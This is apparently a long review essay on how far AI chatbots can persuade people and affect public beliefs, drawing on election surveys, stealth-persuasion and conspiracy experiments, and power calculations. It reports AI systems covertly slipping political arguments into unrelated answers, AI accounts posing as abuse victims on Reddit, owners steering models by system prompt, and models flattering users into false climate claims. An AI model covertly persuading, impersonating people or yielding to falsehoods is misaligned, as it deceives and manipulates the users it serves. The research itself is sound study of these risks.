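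This supports the sceptics, though for a slightly different reason from their usual one, which is that people are hard to reach. Here the researchers paid people to use the chatbot and steered them towards the right topics, so the message did reach them. Most of the effect was still lost, because an aside in an answer about a household budget gets little attention and is soon forgotten.

Survey experiments may also overstate how persuasive a conversation is when it does take place, because paid survey-takers may be easier to persuade than other people. Before the launch, the researchers tested the same two models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, on 1,000 people from Prolific. One overt conversation about UBI moved them by 0.56 SD with DeepSeek and 0.82 SD with Claude, while the registered voters moved by 0.36 SD. However, this is a comparison between two separate experiments.

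### What users noticed

Users in the stealth persuasion group were slightly more likely to feel that the chatbot was biased and trying to persuade them. Their willingness to recommend it and their willingness to keep using it were each 0.11 SD lower. Their trust in it did not fall detectably, and they sent about as many messages as the control group. However, the researchers were paying them to stay, so the message counts are weak evidence of whether they would have left a commercial product.

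Velez and colleagues conclude that a company would have to argue more openly to persuade users more, and that users would then notice. The overt conversation was about ten times as persuasive as the stealth treatment and felt about twelve times as much like persuasion, which is consistent with the two effects growing roughly in proportion. The researchers also took 437 messages that had led to a stealth remark, generated a reply to each under the overt instruction, and scored both replies with a model that predicts users' preferences. The stealth replies scored 0.41 SD higher, so a company that pushed harder would probably make its product less pleasant to use.

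This safeguard is weaker than it sounds. Researchers can detect a difference of 0.13 points on a five-point scale by comparing a thousand users with a control group, but a person using a commercial assistant has no unslanted version to compare it with. The participants also knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasive material. Outside auditors are better placed than users because they can ask a chatbot the same questions every month and check whether its answers change.

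### How often people talk politics with chatbots

A chatbot has its best chance to persuade when the user brings up politics, so it matters how often users do so. The published figures differ widely. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,273 American adults. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analyses 250,000 conversations with its chatbot Claude, and its *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) adds figures for Election Day. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* uses a public data set from Anthropic. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) describes work by Jonathan Nagler of New York University, who examined queries to Grok and a collection of donated ChatGPT conversations called WildChat.

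| Who counted | What they counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Van Green | US adults who used a chatbot for information about the 2026 elections, by mid-October | 8% |
| Free Systems | US Claude conversations on politics and public records, April and May 2026 | about 0.5% |
| Anthropic | US Claude conversations about elections or voting, one week in September | 0.51% |
| Anthropic | US Claude conversations about politics, public policy or social issues, same week | 5.75% |
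| Anthropic | US Claude conversations about elections or voting, on Election Day | over 5% |
| Nagler | Political queries to Grok and in WildChat | 5–18% |

Pew's 8% and Anthropic's 0.51% differ mostly because Pew counted people and Anthropic counted conversations. A person joins the 8% after asking a single question, while every conversation about another subject lowers the 0.51%. According to *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), the 8% of adults make up 15% of chatbot users. If Claude's users were typical, this 15% would have spent 3.4% of their conversations on the election (0.51 ÷ 0.15), or about one in 29, so both figures can easily be true.

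The definition of politics matters just as much. In the same week and sample, Anthropic's share of political queries rises elevenfold when the definition includes public policy and social issues, such as a student's essay on housing law. The product probably explains some of the remaining variation. People use Grok inside X, where they are already arguing about the news, so its share of political queries should be high.

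Timing explains the jump to more than 5%. Free Systems had already found that holding a primary in May raised a state's share of political conversations by about a fifth, compared with states that voted later. On 3 November the whole country was voting, and the share of conversations about the election was about ten times September's. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Elections and AI in 2024* puts election-related activity at just over 1% of Claude's use in the weeks before the 2024 vote, though that figure covers all of Anthropic's products and a longer period.

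Most people want facts. Nagler found many more factual questions, such as when the election is, than questions about whom to choose. Requests for a voting recommendation made up about 0.01% of the Claude conversations in September, which would be some 25 out of 250,000. Free Systems found that 3% of political conversations ended in advice. With political conversations at 0.5% of the total, that is 0.015% of all conversations, close to the Claude figure. Pew's figure looks higher. Of those who used chatbots for election information, 40% wanted suggestions about how to choose a candidate, which would be about 3% of all adults. But these people may have asked only once in the whole campaign.

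Some voters who asked chatbots for advice got a direct answer. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a Los Angeles voter who wanted to keep the Republican Spencer Pratt from winning the mayor's office and was undecided between two other candidates. Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass.

Velez and colleagues suspect that people who raise politics with a chatbot are the most politically engaged and so the hardest to persuade. A reader who commented on the Free Systems analysis argues instead that people ask about things they are unsure of, so the answers may sway them more than unrequested information would. Each is probably right, but about different contests. Anthropic found that people were much more likely to ask for help deciding when the contest was a judicial race or a ballot measure. Party loyalty gives voters the least guidance in those contests.

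### Chatbots that text voters

Some campaigns now use chatbots to start conversations, since they can't wait for people to ask. According to Deseret News (2026), a company called Convos builds a chatbot from a candidate's website, past remarks and favourite talking points. The company sends mass text messages, and the chatbot answers anyone who replies.

Few voters reply to campaign texts. In the campaign that Tadepalli cites, 1.7% of voters replied, and 10–20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more, or two or three per thousand voters texted. Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election, according to Urban Milwaukee, a group supporting Chris Taylor used a Convos chatbot to text more than 1.1 million voters it had identified as undecided, and just over 10,000 (about 0.9%) responded. If the chatbot had permanently persuaded one in twenty of them, the rate Chen and colleagues assumed for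 people who talk to a chatbot, the campaign would have gained about 500 votes.

One vendor reports more. In WNYC's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, Marty Santalucia of Vector Political puts the reply rate at 5–10% and says 10–20% of those who reply exchange ten or more texts. He also says the firm had sent 2.5 million messages and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one per hundred messages. The two rates are consistent if each voter received several texts, but he has an interest in reporting the higher one.

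The method is not expensive, even though few people reply. In the published version of their estimate, which Simon quotes, Chen and colleagues put the cost at $48–$75 per persuaded voter, against $100 for traditional campaigning. If one conversation in twenty persuades a voter, $48 per persuaded voter works out to $2.40 per conversation, nearly all of it spent finding people who will talk. Chen and colleagues used models from 2024 and early 2025 that were only about as persuasive as campaign advertisements, so today's models should cost less per vote.

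But a campaign would soon run out of people to talk to. At $48–$75 each, the roughly 57,000 votes Chen and colleagues projected from a nationwide advertisement would cost between $2.7 million and $4.3 million, a tiny sum next to the $7 billion campaigns spent on advertising in the 2026 cycle. So money doesn't limit the method, yet Chen and colleagues say traditional campaigning is still much easier to scale up. In the experiments by Hause Lin and colleagues, one Trump supporter wrote after talking with a chatbot that Kamala Harris was "starting to look really trustworthy". The Spokesman-Review, which quotes the exchange, notes that campaigns will struggle to get sceptical voters into such a conversation.

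### A rough ceiling

These figures give a rough upper limit on what chatbots could have done to American opinion in the 2026 campaign. Suppose that every AI company had told its assistant to argue for the same candidate whenever a user asked about the election. Pew's 8% of adults would have met the argument. In the experiment by Lin and colleagues, one conversation moved American voters by at most about four points on a 100-point scale, and Canadian and Polish voters by about ten. Average opinion among all adults would then have moved by:

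0.08 × 4 ≈ 0.3 points, or 0.08 × 10 = 0.8 points

This assumes that everyone who looked for election information had a full persuasive conversation, remembered it when they voted, and saw no opposing message that cancelled its effect. The real effect was presumably far smaller, because an ordinary assistant that explains how to register to vote does not argue for any candidate.

The limit is higher for obscure questions. The overt conversation about UBI shifted answers to the yes/no item by 21 points, and 8% of that is 1.7 points, enough to lift a ballot measure from 49% to 50.7%. The limit also depends on Pew's 8%, which comes from a survey that closed on 18 October, before the surge in election questions. If the final share was twice as high, the first two results would double to 0.6 and 1.6 points.

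Stealth persuasion doesn't need the user to ask, but it shifts each person's views less. Pew Research Center (2026) found that about a quarter of American adults use chatbots daily, which is close to the frequency of use that Velez and colleagues paid for. If a single company served all of those people and inserted arguments about UBI into their chats for eight weeks, a one-point shift among them would move national support by about a quarter of a point.

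### Why the effect could be larger

Velez and colleagues list several ways a determined company could do more than they did. Their instruction to the chatbot was deliberately restrained, and it was the only thing they changed, whereas training a model to persuade can make it considerably more effective. Only 28% of participants ever switched from DeepSeek to Claude, the more persuasive of the two models. Training would strengthen each remark about UBI but would not create more occasions to make one, so it would mainly affect the factor of five, not the factor of two.

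Velez and colleagues tested only one issue, which could bias their result in either direction. They expect smaller effects on subjects where people already take sides. They also found that immigration came up in only 0.3% of the platform's conversations and abortion in 0.04%, compared with 1.8% for economic problems. A company could instead lean slightly left or right on everything, which would affect many more conversations, including some of the 5.75% that concern politics in the broad sense, but would also give auditors more to find. Nobody has tested this, so the effect of a slight slant across hundreds of subjects over several years is unknown. Velez and colleagues don't know how long the effect they measured lasted, because it was so small that they cancelled a second survey planned for four weeks after the first.

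People are also using chatbots more. Guskin and Schreier (2026), in *Americans are increasingly using AI bots*, cite Pew figures showing that 49% of American adults have used one, up from 33% in 2024. If all of them asked about an election and met an assistant that argued for one side, the ceiling would rise to between two and five points. There is some reason to expect less than that. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*, from Caucus AI, reports a May 2026 poll in which 15% of registered voters planned to get political information from chatbots. That is roughly twice the share of adults who told Pew in October that they were getting election information that way. The polls asked different questions of different groups, which may partly explain the gap, but people also often plan to read more about politics than they do. In the Pew survey, 11% of adults under 50 asked chatbots about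 the elections, against 4% of older adults, so the overall share will probably grow as the younger group ages.

Small effects can decide close elections, as Velez and colleagues acknowledge. A campaign pays for every conversation, while a company that already has the users would pay almost nothing to slant its answers. In a state that one party wins by half a point, the company would not have to persuade many people. But voters are hardest to move in a contest between two parties, so even the one-point effect that Velez and colleagues measured on UBI is probably too high an estimate there.

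The most worrying evidence from outside the laboratory comes from a secret experiment on Reddit users who had not consented to it. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) describes how researchers in Zurich ran accounts written by OpenAI's GPT-4o on r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change their mind. The accounts ranked at the 98th percentile of the forum's users at changing minds. When OpenAI had contractors rate GPT-4o's arguments against those of forum users, it ranked at about the 78th percentile, so it was more persuasive than the ratings suggested.

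Some of the accounts used invented identities, including a rape victim, a counsellor for abuse victims and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Linch thinks this makes the experiment more realistic, because anyone who uses AI to manipulate people will also lie. An invented identity can also help an AI get past source discounting, because a reader who would be wary of an unsigned argument about sexual violence has good reason to listen to someone who seems to have lived through it.

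The forum's users had asked to be argued with, so the AI did not have to win their attention, which is the hardest part for a campaign. The AI's percentile rank also doesn't measure how often it changed minds. If most comments on the forum persuade nobody, an account can outrank 98% of users and still fail most of the time. The experiment is better evidence about the many other places where people ask strangers for advice, such as a parents' group discussing whether to vaccinate, where an AI posing as a parent would already have people's attention. Linch gives more weight to how little AI persuasion has visibly achieved in the world than to the laboratory results, and guesses that current systems are somewhere between an average person and an average professional at persuasion in its broadest sense.

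## What changes when people rely on AI for information

Participants in persuasion experiments usually talk to an unfamiliar chatbot only once. Some researchers think the larger danger comes from assistants that people consult every day and have learned to trust.

Beth Barnes, who later founded the AI evaluation group METR, described how that trust could form in *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021). An assistant gives correct answers on everyday matters that its user can check, such as a recipe or a train time. The user reasonably concludes that it knows more than their friends, and starts to believe it on matters they can't check, such as whether a new vaccine is safe. Eventually they let it summarise the news.

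People's habit of discounting claims from sources that seem uninformed or biased offers little protection when the source is an AI assistant. An assistant that has been right a hundred times about spreadsheets seems reliable and knowledgeable, and any motive behind its answers is hard to see because the company that writes its instructions is not part of the conversation. Trusting such a source is usually sensible, so the danger is in cases where its good record on small questions is no evidence that its answer to a large one is right.

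It is not clear how much people trust AI today. Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?* (2026) reports that AI has not gained the public's confidence and that people trust its makers even less. Users are more positive. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,499 British adults conducted just after the July 2024 general election. Among those who had used chatbots for political information, 87% rated them accurate and 62% thought them politically neutral. These people had chosen to use chatbots, so we would expect them to think well of the answers. But people who trust AI more do seem to be more influenced by it. In the four-week Italian study by Carrillo and colleagues, the people whose opinions the chatbots changed most tended to trust AI more. They also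 tended to enjoy thinking hard about problems, so they were not simply careless.

### Steering by owners and governments

Grok's claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa show how quickly a change inside a company can reach the public. xAI, which makes Grok, blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives its model. Changing the prompt didn't require retraining the model or buying advertising. The episode is good evidence that an owner can steer a model, but it doesn't show how many users believed the claims.

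Better evidence about users comes from two shopping experiments with 2,012 participants by Francesco Salvi, Alejandro Cuevas and Manoel Horta Ribeiro, summarised in the research newsletter The Commonplace (2026). The researchers chose at random which products to treat as sponsored, so quality could not explain why people picked them. People using chat assistants picked the sponsored products at nearly three times the rate of people using a traditional search engine. Few participants noticed they were being steered, and a "Sponsored" label did not help much.

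The effect in the shopping experiments is much larger than the one Velez and colleagues found when their chatbot slipped remarks about universal basic income into other conversations. The difference makes sense, because shoppers have asked for a recommendation and probably have no strong view about which kettle to buy. The experiments therefore give more reason to worry about AI steering people on obscure questions than on partisan ones.

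A government that controls AI companies has more power than one company in a competitive market, since it can give every permitted assistant the same slant and block the others. China's 2023 rules on generative AI already require AI services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values". *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* raises this concern too, but predicts that AI will mostly reinforce existing habits and that most people will go on consuming little political news. It also predicts that AI will make monitoring easier for governments and groups that lacked the staff for it.

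These are predictions rather than measured effects. The added harm may also be smaller than it looks in countries where the state already controls television and newspapers, because citizens would be replacing one slanted source with another. It would be larger if people had been using foreign assistants to get around censorship and then lost access to them.

### Time and attachment

Barnes accepted most of the sceptics' evidence about campaigns. Only about 5% of Americans switched between leaning Republican and leaning Democratic from 2011 to 2017, and short messages rarely had much effect. But she thought campaigns were weak partly because they get only minutes with each voter. Friends and partners probably influence people far more, although this is hard to measure. An AI could spend as much time with a person as a partner does, so each conversation could have a temporary effect as long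 as the person trusted the AI and came back before the effect wore off.

A simple calculation shows what coming back might do. Suppose one conversation moves a person by A points and a share r of the change survives until the next. If the changes add up, the total approaches

A ÷ (1 − r)

If each conversation shifts views by 10 points and 40% of the shift survives a month, roughly the rate in the 2025 British study, the total shift from monthly conversations would settle at 10 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 17 points. With weekly conversations, about 80% would survive each gap and the total would reach 50 points, which is not believable, so the shifts can't simply add up. At the other extreme, each conversation might only restore the original 10 points. Even that would matter, because shifts can otherwise fade. In the contest with expert persuaders, a shift of about 13 points had fallen to 2 when researchers checked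 5 to 10 months later.

The available studies point towards the lower figure. In the Italian study, participants' conviction in their positions changed little from week to week. In the study by Velez and colleagues, people who received the most hidden arguments were no more persuaded than those who received the fewest. Neither study used an AI that people had come to regard as a friend.

Barnes described three possible systems and estimated how likely about $100 million of effort was to make each one feasible at least a year before AI could plan strategically over long periods.

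| System | What it achieves with about half the people who use it | Barnes's estimate in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Highly competent persuader | After one conversation, they trust it above other sources for several days, although someone warned them that it might lie | 15% |
| Companion | After some months they are attached to it, and it sways their opinions as much as a charismatic, opinionated partner | 30% |
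| Assistant | They turn to it before their friends and let it filter their news | 30% |

She called these "very made-up numbers". She also thought that evolution had probably made people hard to manipulate, and that past alarms about epistemic decline had mostly been wrong.

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) is the closest recent test of her argument. In this Google DeepMind study, 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15–20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot drew on earlier conversations, another's drew on a long questionnaire about the person, and a third's had no information about them.

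People felt closer to the chatbot each day, by about 0.15 points on a scale where the average was 4.2. They also rated it as more competent and became more willing to take its advice. Personalisation did not speed up the growth in closeness, and at first it made people less willing to take advice, perhaps because an unfamiliar chatbot that knew so much about them seemed presumptuous. By the end, participants were more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice than a friend or an expert. Their comfort with human advisers had fallen in two of the three groups, but not in the group whose chatbot used the questionnaire.

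This fits Barnes's claim that time matters, and it suggests that companies can gain users' confidence without detailed profiles of them. The support is weak, though. Every group talked to an AI, so the effect of the chatbot can't be separated from the effect of answering the same questions five days in a row. About 10% of participants dropped out, and they may have liked the chatbot less than those who finished. The study also covered personal relationships, not political or factual beliefs, and participants had only an hour and a half of conversation, far less time than people spend with a partner.

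People use ChatGPT far more for information than for companionship. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, cite an analysis of 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which 24.4% of use was for seeking information, while only 1.9% of messages concerned relationships or personal reflection. Their own experiment concerns these practical uses. They randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. Those who stopped for two weeks felt slightly less lonely and spent more time with other people, partly because they asked people for help they would otherwise have got from AI. The experiment did not measure beliefs, but a colleague who helps with a spreadsheet may also mention that a rumour is false, and people who ask an assistant instead have fewer such conversations.

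### Flattery

An AI assistant can mislead people without anyone intending it. Companies train models partly on users' ratings, and users like agreement, so models learn to agree with them, which researchers call sycophancy. Yang and colleagues classify it as an unintended form of AI persuasion, and Barnes expected training on customer feedback to entrench people's misconceptions.

Experiments provide strong evidence that models flatter users. International Business Times UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims When Challenged* (2026) describes research backed by UNESCO and University College London in which all 15 models eventually abandoned accurate answers about the climate after users pushed back. This matters most for people who hold a false belief firmly, because they are the ones who will argue. Tomaino found that people argue less with an AI than with a person.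 Together, these findings suggest that people who accept what an assistant says absorb its errors, while those who dispute it can get it to agree with their own false beliefs.

There is much less evidence that flattery changes what people believe about public affairs. Luettgau and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to support whatever participants already thought about topics such as immigration and climate change. Participants' beliefs in true and false statements changed no differently from those of people who used ordinary GPT-4o. But the comparison averaged over people who began with accurate beliefs and people who began with inaccurate ones, so benefit to the first group could have hidden harm to the second.

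The evidence on the worst known cases is observational. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analyses 185 reports of harm, about half from users and half from relatives, partners and others. Raters judged that 102 cases involved delusions, most often a belief that the AI was conscious. In 59 of the 185, the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs. People came forward because something had gone wrong, so these figures can't show how common such harm is. They also can't show whether the delusions would have developed without the chatbot. They do show that flattery can accompany severe harm to a few people, even if it barely affects the average user.

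### Letting AI do the thinking

People normally rely on others for knowledge. For example, most believe that smoking causes cancer without having read the research. Guingrich and colleagues try to define when relying on AI becomes a problem. They separate assisted offloading, in which a person works through reasons and comparisons that the AI supplies, from automated offloading, in which the person takes little part in forming the belief. They also distinguish an isolated belief, such as which shop is cheapest, from one that changes many others. A person who adopts an AI's view of which newspapers are honest will judge thousands of later stories differently. This framework is conceptual, and the experiments so far mostly concern single answers.

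*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people answered difficult questions and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions on which the AI's advice was wrong. Access to that advice almost eliminated "I don't know" answers, whether people had asked for it or it appeared on the screen unrequested. People with access to the advice were right about a third as often as those without it, yet nearly twice as confident.

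Accuracy fell because of the choice of questions, and an assistant that is usually right would raise it instead. It is more worrying that participants said "I don't know" less often, because admitting ignorance prompts people to look for another source. Participants were more careful when they were paid for correct answers and penalised for wrong ones, but they still declined to answer far less often than people without AI. People have that kind of incentive when choosing a mortgage, but almost none when forming a view on tariffs.

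Evidence about lasting damage to people's reasoning is less settled. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites research by Gerlich in which frequent users of AI tools did worse on critical thinking. This is a correlation, and people who dislike effortful thinking may be more drawn to AI. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) provides stronger evidence from randomised trials, in which people who had worked with AI gave up sooner and did worse when they had to work alone. The trials tested performance on tasks rather than political judgement, and nobody knows whether the effect would build up over years. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* raises the possibility, so far only conjecture, that people may lose the habit of asking questions if an assistant solves problems before they notice them.

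### Loops between people and models

Models learn from what people write, and people pick up habits from models, so each could gradually make the other less varied. The clearest evidence is about vocabulary. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model’s Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) analysed 737,083 hours of podcast talk, screened for unscripted speech. Words that ChatGPT favours, such as "delve" and "meticulous", became abruptly more common after its release, compared with an estimate of how often people would otherwise have used them. In an experiment with 496 people, a short conversation with a chatbot led participants to adopt its words, and they kept using them after a distracting task.

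This establishes half of a feedback loop, and only for words. A person who says "delve" has not adopted an opinion, and people copy words more easily than convictions. To show a loop in beliefs, researchers would have to find that people adopt the views in a model's output and write them down, and that training on that text makes later models' output favor those views more strongly. Yang and colleagues think feedback loops are already making people's ideas more uniform and may later fragment the public. There is good evidence that language is becoming more uniform, but the predictions about beliefs are still conjectural.

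Relying on AI could produce uniformity and fragmentation at the same time. If most people use the same two or three assistants, they may see the same framing on subjects they have no view about. On subjects they care about, a personalised assistant may tell each of them what they want to hear, which *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* calls an "epistemic silo".

Relying on one shared source can do harm even when it is more accurate than the sources it replaces. Suppose 101 people must settle a series of yes-or-no questions by majority vote. If each consults a different source that is right 80% of the time, and the sources' errors are independent, the majority will almost never be wrong. If all 101 consult one assistant that is right 95% of the time, each person is better informed, but the majority is wrong on one question in 20, and nobody disagrees. To avoid this, a society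 needs some people to make different errors, or at least to check other sources. Real sources are never fully independent, since newspapers copy one another, so the real harm would be smaller. But the example shows how tests of individual accuracy can miss damage to public epistemics.

### When AI leaves people better informed

Much of the direct evidence on what people learn from chatbots is reassuring. Luettgau and colleagues ran randomised trials with a total of 2,858 British participants. In the main trial, 1,147 people rated their agreement with true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19. They then researched two of these topics, using either a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral) or a search engine, and rated the statements again.

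After doing research, participants believed more of the true statements and fewer of the false ones, and they improved by nearly the same amount whether they used AI or search. The chatbot users finished 6–10% sooner. Neither method changed trust in institutions or made people's views more extreme. Participants moved somewhat towards progressive positions after their research, but the shift was equal in both groups, so a left-leaning chatbot can't explain it.

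In the remaining trials, the researchers told GPT-4o to flatter or to persuade, and participants still learned as much as they did from the ordinary version. This seems to conflict with the large opinion shifts in other persuasion experiments. One explanation is that the shifts may have cancelled out in the average, because the persuasive chatbot argued for a randomly chosen side and so would have pushed some people towards the truth and others away from it.

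The trials were also limited to four familiar topics and to models from 2024 that mostly could not search the web. They left out chatbots known for strong political bias, so they are evidence about mainstream assistants in ordinary use, not about Grok with altered instructions. The comparison with search engines is also dated, because search engines now put AI summaries at the top of their results.

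*Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026) found a smaller benefit in three countries, where people who had used a chatbot were 0.097 SD better than a control group at telling true claims from false ones. An effect of that size would be easy to miss in ordinary life, but static text and links produced no detectable improvement.

Chatbots' answers about elections are also better than many people feared. In the Brennan Center's tests, six chatbots refused to endorse election conspiracy theories, including Grok and the Chinese model DeepSeek, according to Bode and Groome. An owner's strong views or a government's strong censorship therefore does not necessarily distort a chatbot's answers on every subject. Those tests and the climate research measure different things, since a chatbot can reject a false claim at first and still give way to a user who keeps insisting.

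Bode and Groome also describe an audit by Kevin Greene of Princeton University, who asked AI systems when, where and how to vote and who was eligible. About 92–95% of the answers were accurate, with lower accuracy in Spanish than in English or Chinese. If the 8% of American adults who sought election information from chatbots, about 20 million people, had each asked one such question, between 1 million and 1.6 million would have received a wrong answer. Many of those errors would be harmless, but a wrong deadline can keep someone from voting, and a person who gets a confident answer has little reason to check it with the election office.

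AI can also correct people who are already misinformed. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, found that conversations with AI reduced false beliefs about the 2020 election among 1,802 Republicans, most of all among the firmest deniers. A reader commenting on a Forethought newsletter suggests that most of the work of getting facts right is clerical, such as tracing a claim to its origin and finding the best arguments against it. People seldom have time for this, the reader says, and AI could do much more of it, but people must also want to know the truth, which a checking tool can't supply.

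### The same mechanism for truth and falsehood

These benefits and the feared harms come from the same process. People ask a question or explain a doubt, the assistant responds with specific claims, and they update their beliefs because the claims seem relevant and the assistant seems knowledgeable. This can happen whether or not the claims are true.

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model instructed to argue either for or against it. The models had their usual safeguards, but the researchers had told them they could lie. Models arguing for the theory raised belief substantially and models arguing against it lowered belief substantially, with no consistent advantage for the truth. People whose chatbot promoted the theory rated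 the chatbot more informative and collaborative, and came away trusting AI more.

*The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI*, published in the journal Philosophy & Technology, explains how such AI could affect even careful people. Ordinarily, being persuaded by an argument is some evidence that its conclusion is true, because good arguments are easier to find for true claims. If a machine can make an equally convincing case for anything, being persuaded is no longer evidence. Philosophers call this an undercutting defeater, which is a reason to stop relying on a piece of evidence but not a reason to think the conclusion is false.

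Suppose a person thinks a claim is 50% likely to be true, and an AI would convince them of it 40% of the time whether it is true or false. Being convinced is then no evidence for the claim, so their estimate should stay at 50%. Now suppose the AI has instructions to use only accurate information, which lowers its success rate for false claims to 10% but leaves the rate for true claims at 40%. Being convinced should now raise the person's estimate to 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.1) = 80%. The conversation may feel the same in both cases, so the person can't tell from it which estimate applies.

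Costello and colleagues found that telling the model to give only accurate information sharply reduced its power to promote conspiracy theories, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 refused almost entirely to argue for them. Arguments against a theory produced large changes of mind more often than arguments for it, and later corrections reversed the effect of the arguments for it. Participants who had heard the case against a theory also wrote much better mock social media posts, while those who had heard the case for it wrote posts much like everyone else's. False beliefs may therefore spread less readily from person to person than true ones.

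Later corrections help only people who receive them. Researchers can make sure that everyone in a study does, but nothing guarantees this outside a study. Someone who gets most of their information from one assistant would depend on that assistant to correct itself. Instructions to be accurate also help only if whoever runs the assistant chooses to give them. The companies behind the leading assistants have a commercial reason to do so, since users who catch an assistant lying may leave. A government or political movement that runs its own model may have no such reason, and little in the conversation itself would warn users that the model was misleading them.

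## Which measurements would separate the two views

Much of the existing evidence fits both views, so more evidence of the same kind would not settle the argument. The table shows what each view predicts for the same quantities. Neither camp has published such a list, so the predictions are inferences from each camp's arguments.

| Quantity | If AI threatens collapse | If the fear is overstated | Would measuring it separate the views? |
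|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of one assigned conversation as models improve | Large and rising | Large and perhaps rising | No, same prediction |
| Effect in ordinary use as models improve | Rises with each generation | Stays near zero, because few people give politics their attention | Yes |
| Growth with repeated exposure | Continues for months or years | Levels off within weeks | Yes, if the study is long enough |
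| Persistence of one conversation | Mostly fades within a year | Mostly fades within a year | No, same prediction |
| Effect on people who trust their assistant | Much larger, and trust survives the assistant's errors | Larger, but trust falls as errors come to light | Only if researchers follow trust after an error |
| Accuracy of public beliefs over time | Falls, most of all where assistants are wrong | Holds steady or improves | Yes, but slowly |
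| Trust in reliable sources | Falls | May well fall, mostly for reasons other than AI | Only if it falls faster among AI users |

Simon already accepts that AI persuades people in experiments, so finding another large effect in a paid conversation would not separate the two views. Both sides also accept that the effect fades, since Barnes's argument depends on an assistant being able to repeat itself, not on the effect of any one conversation lasting. Simon considers lost trust a bigger danger than changed votes, so a further fall in trust would surprise neither side.

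The row on trusting users separates the two views less clearly, because sceptics who rely on the theory of epistemic vigilance should also expect people to believe a source with a good record. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) reports that AI summaries in search results swayed people more if they trusted AI, which both sides can accept. The two sides disagree about what happens after an assistant misleads its users, and hardly anyone has measured that.

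### What survey experiments can still settle

Survey experiments are cheap and good at comparing models, instructions and warnings. Running the same test on every new model would show whether persuasive power is still rising. But published work lags behind new models. Linch notes that before June 2026 the studies covered only models from 2024 and 2025, and that practical and ethical limits stop researchers from finding out everything a model can do.

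Random assignment to a chatbot also doesn't isolate the effect of a particular feature of the conversation, such as incivility. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) gives the example of a 40-year-old therapist and a 22-year-old internet troll whom researchers assign to the same uncivil chatbot. Each of them writes half of the conversation, so the two conversations will differ, and comparing them with a control group shows only the effect of being assigned to that chatbot. The same problem makes it hard to test whether facts do most of the persuading, because a curious participant draws more facts out of a chatbot and may also be readier to change her mind.

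Results also depend on which outcome researchers measure. In the petition study, Hackenburg and colleagues asked people how much they had learned. Across the 15 conditions of the first experiment, the answers correlated strongly with how much opinions changed (0.87) but not with how many more people signed (−0.15). Researchers who measure only opinions could therefore misidentify the most dangerous chatbot.

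A cheap experiment that nobody seems to have run would help separate the views. Researchers could give people an assistant for a few months, then have either that assistant or an unfamiliar one argue with them openly. Velez and colleagues came close, but their participants had the overt conversation with a separate chatbot inside the survey. In their stealth group, the effect was 0.060 SD among people who had trusted the platform beforehand and 0.021 SD among those who had not. The worried side would predict a difference in that direction, but this one could easily be chance. Judging by the reported p-value of 0.38, the experiment could reliably have detected only a difference of about 0.12 SD or more.

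### How many people a small effect takes

Two randomly chosen groups will differ a little by chance because opinions vary from person to person. With n people in each group, the typical size of that difference, called the standard error, is √(2 ÷ n) standard deviations (SD). By convention, researchers treat an effect as real if the measured difference is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero in either direction. When there is no effect, this "5% two-sided test" gives a false alarm one time in 20.

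Researchers also want a good chance of detecting an effect that is really there, usually 80%, which they call 80% power. For that, the true effect has to lie another 0.84 standard errors out, or 2.8 in all. Writing d for the true effect in SD, this gives:

People needed per group = 2 × 2.8² ÷ d² ≈ 15.7 ÷ d²

| True effect | Example | People per group | People per group if earlier opinions explain 80% of the variation |
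|---|---|---|---|
| 0.36 SD | One overt conversation about UBI | 120 | 24 |
| 0.10 SD | Three times the stealth effect | 1,570 | 310 |
| 0.05 SD | | 6,300 | 1,300 |
| 0.034 SD | Eight weeks of stealth persuasion | 13,600 | 2,700 |

Detecting an effect a tenth as large takes about a hundred times as many people. This is one reason the literature has many survey experiments and few field experiments.

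The last column shows how Velez and colleagues managed with far fewer than 13,600 people per group. At the end of their study they had answers from 1,154 people in the stealth group and 1,412 in the two comparison groups combined. Comparing the averages alone would have given a standard error of √(1 ÷ 1,154 + 1 ÷ 1,412) ≈ 0.040 SD. But someone who strongly supported a basic income in July will probably still support it in September, whatever a chatbot tells her. The researchers had measured each person's view several times before the treatment. They used those answers and a few other facts about each person to predict the final answer, then compared the groups on the difference between the actual and predicted answers.

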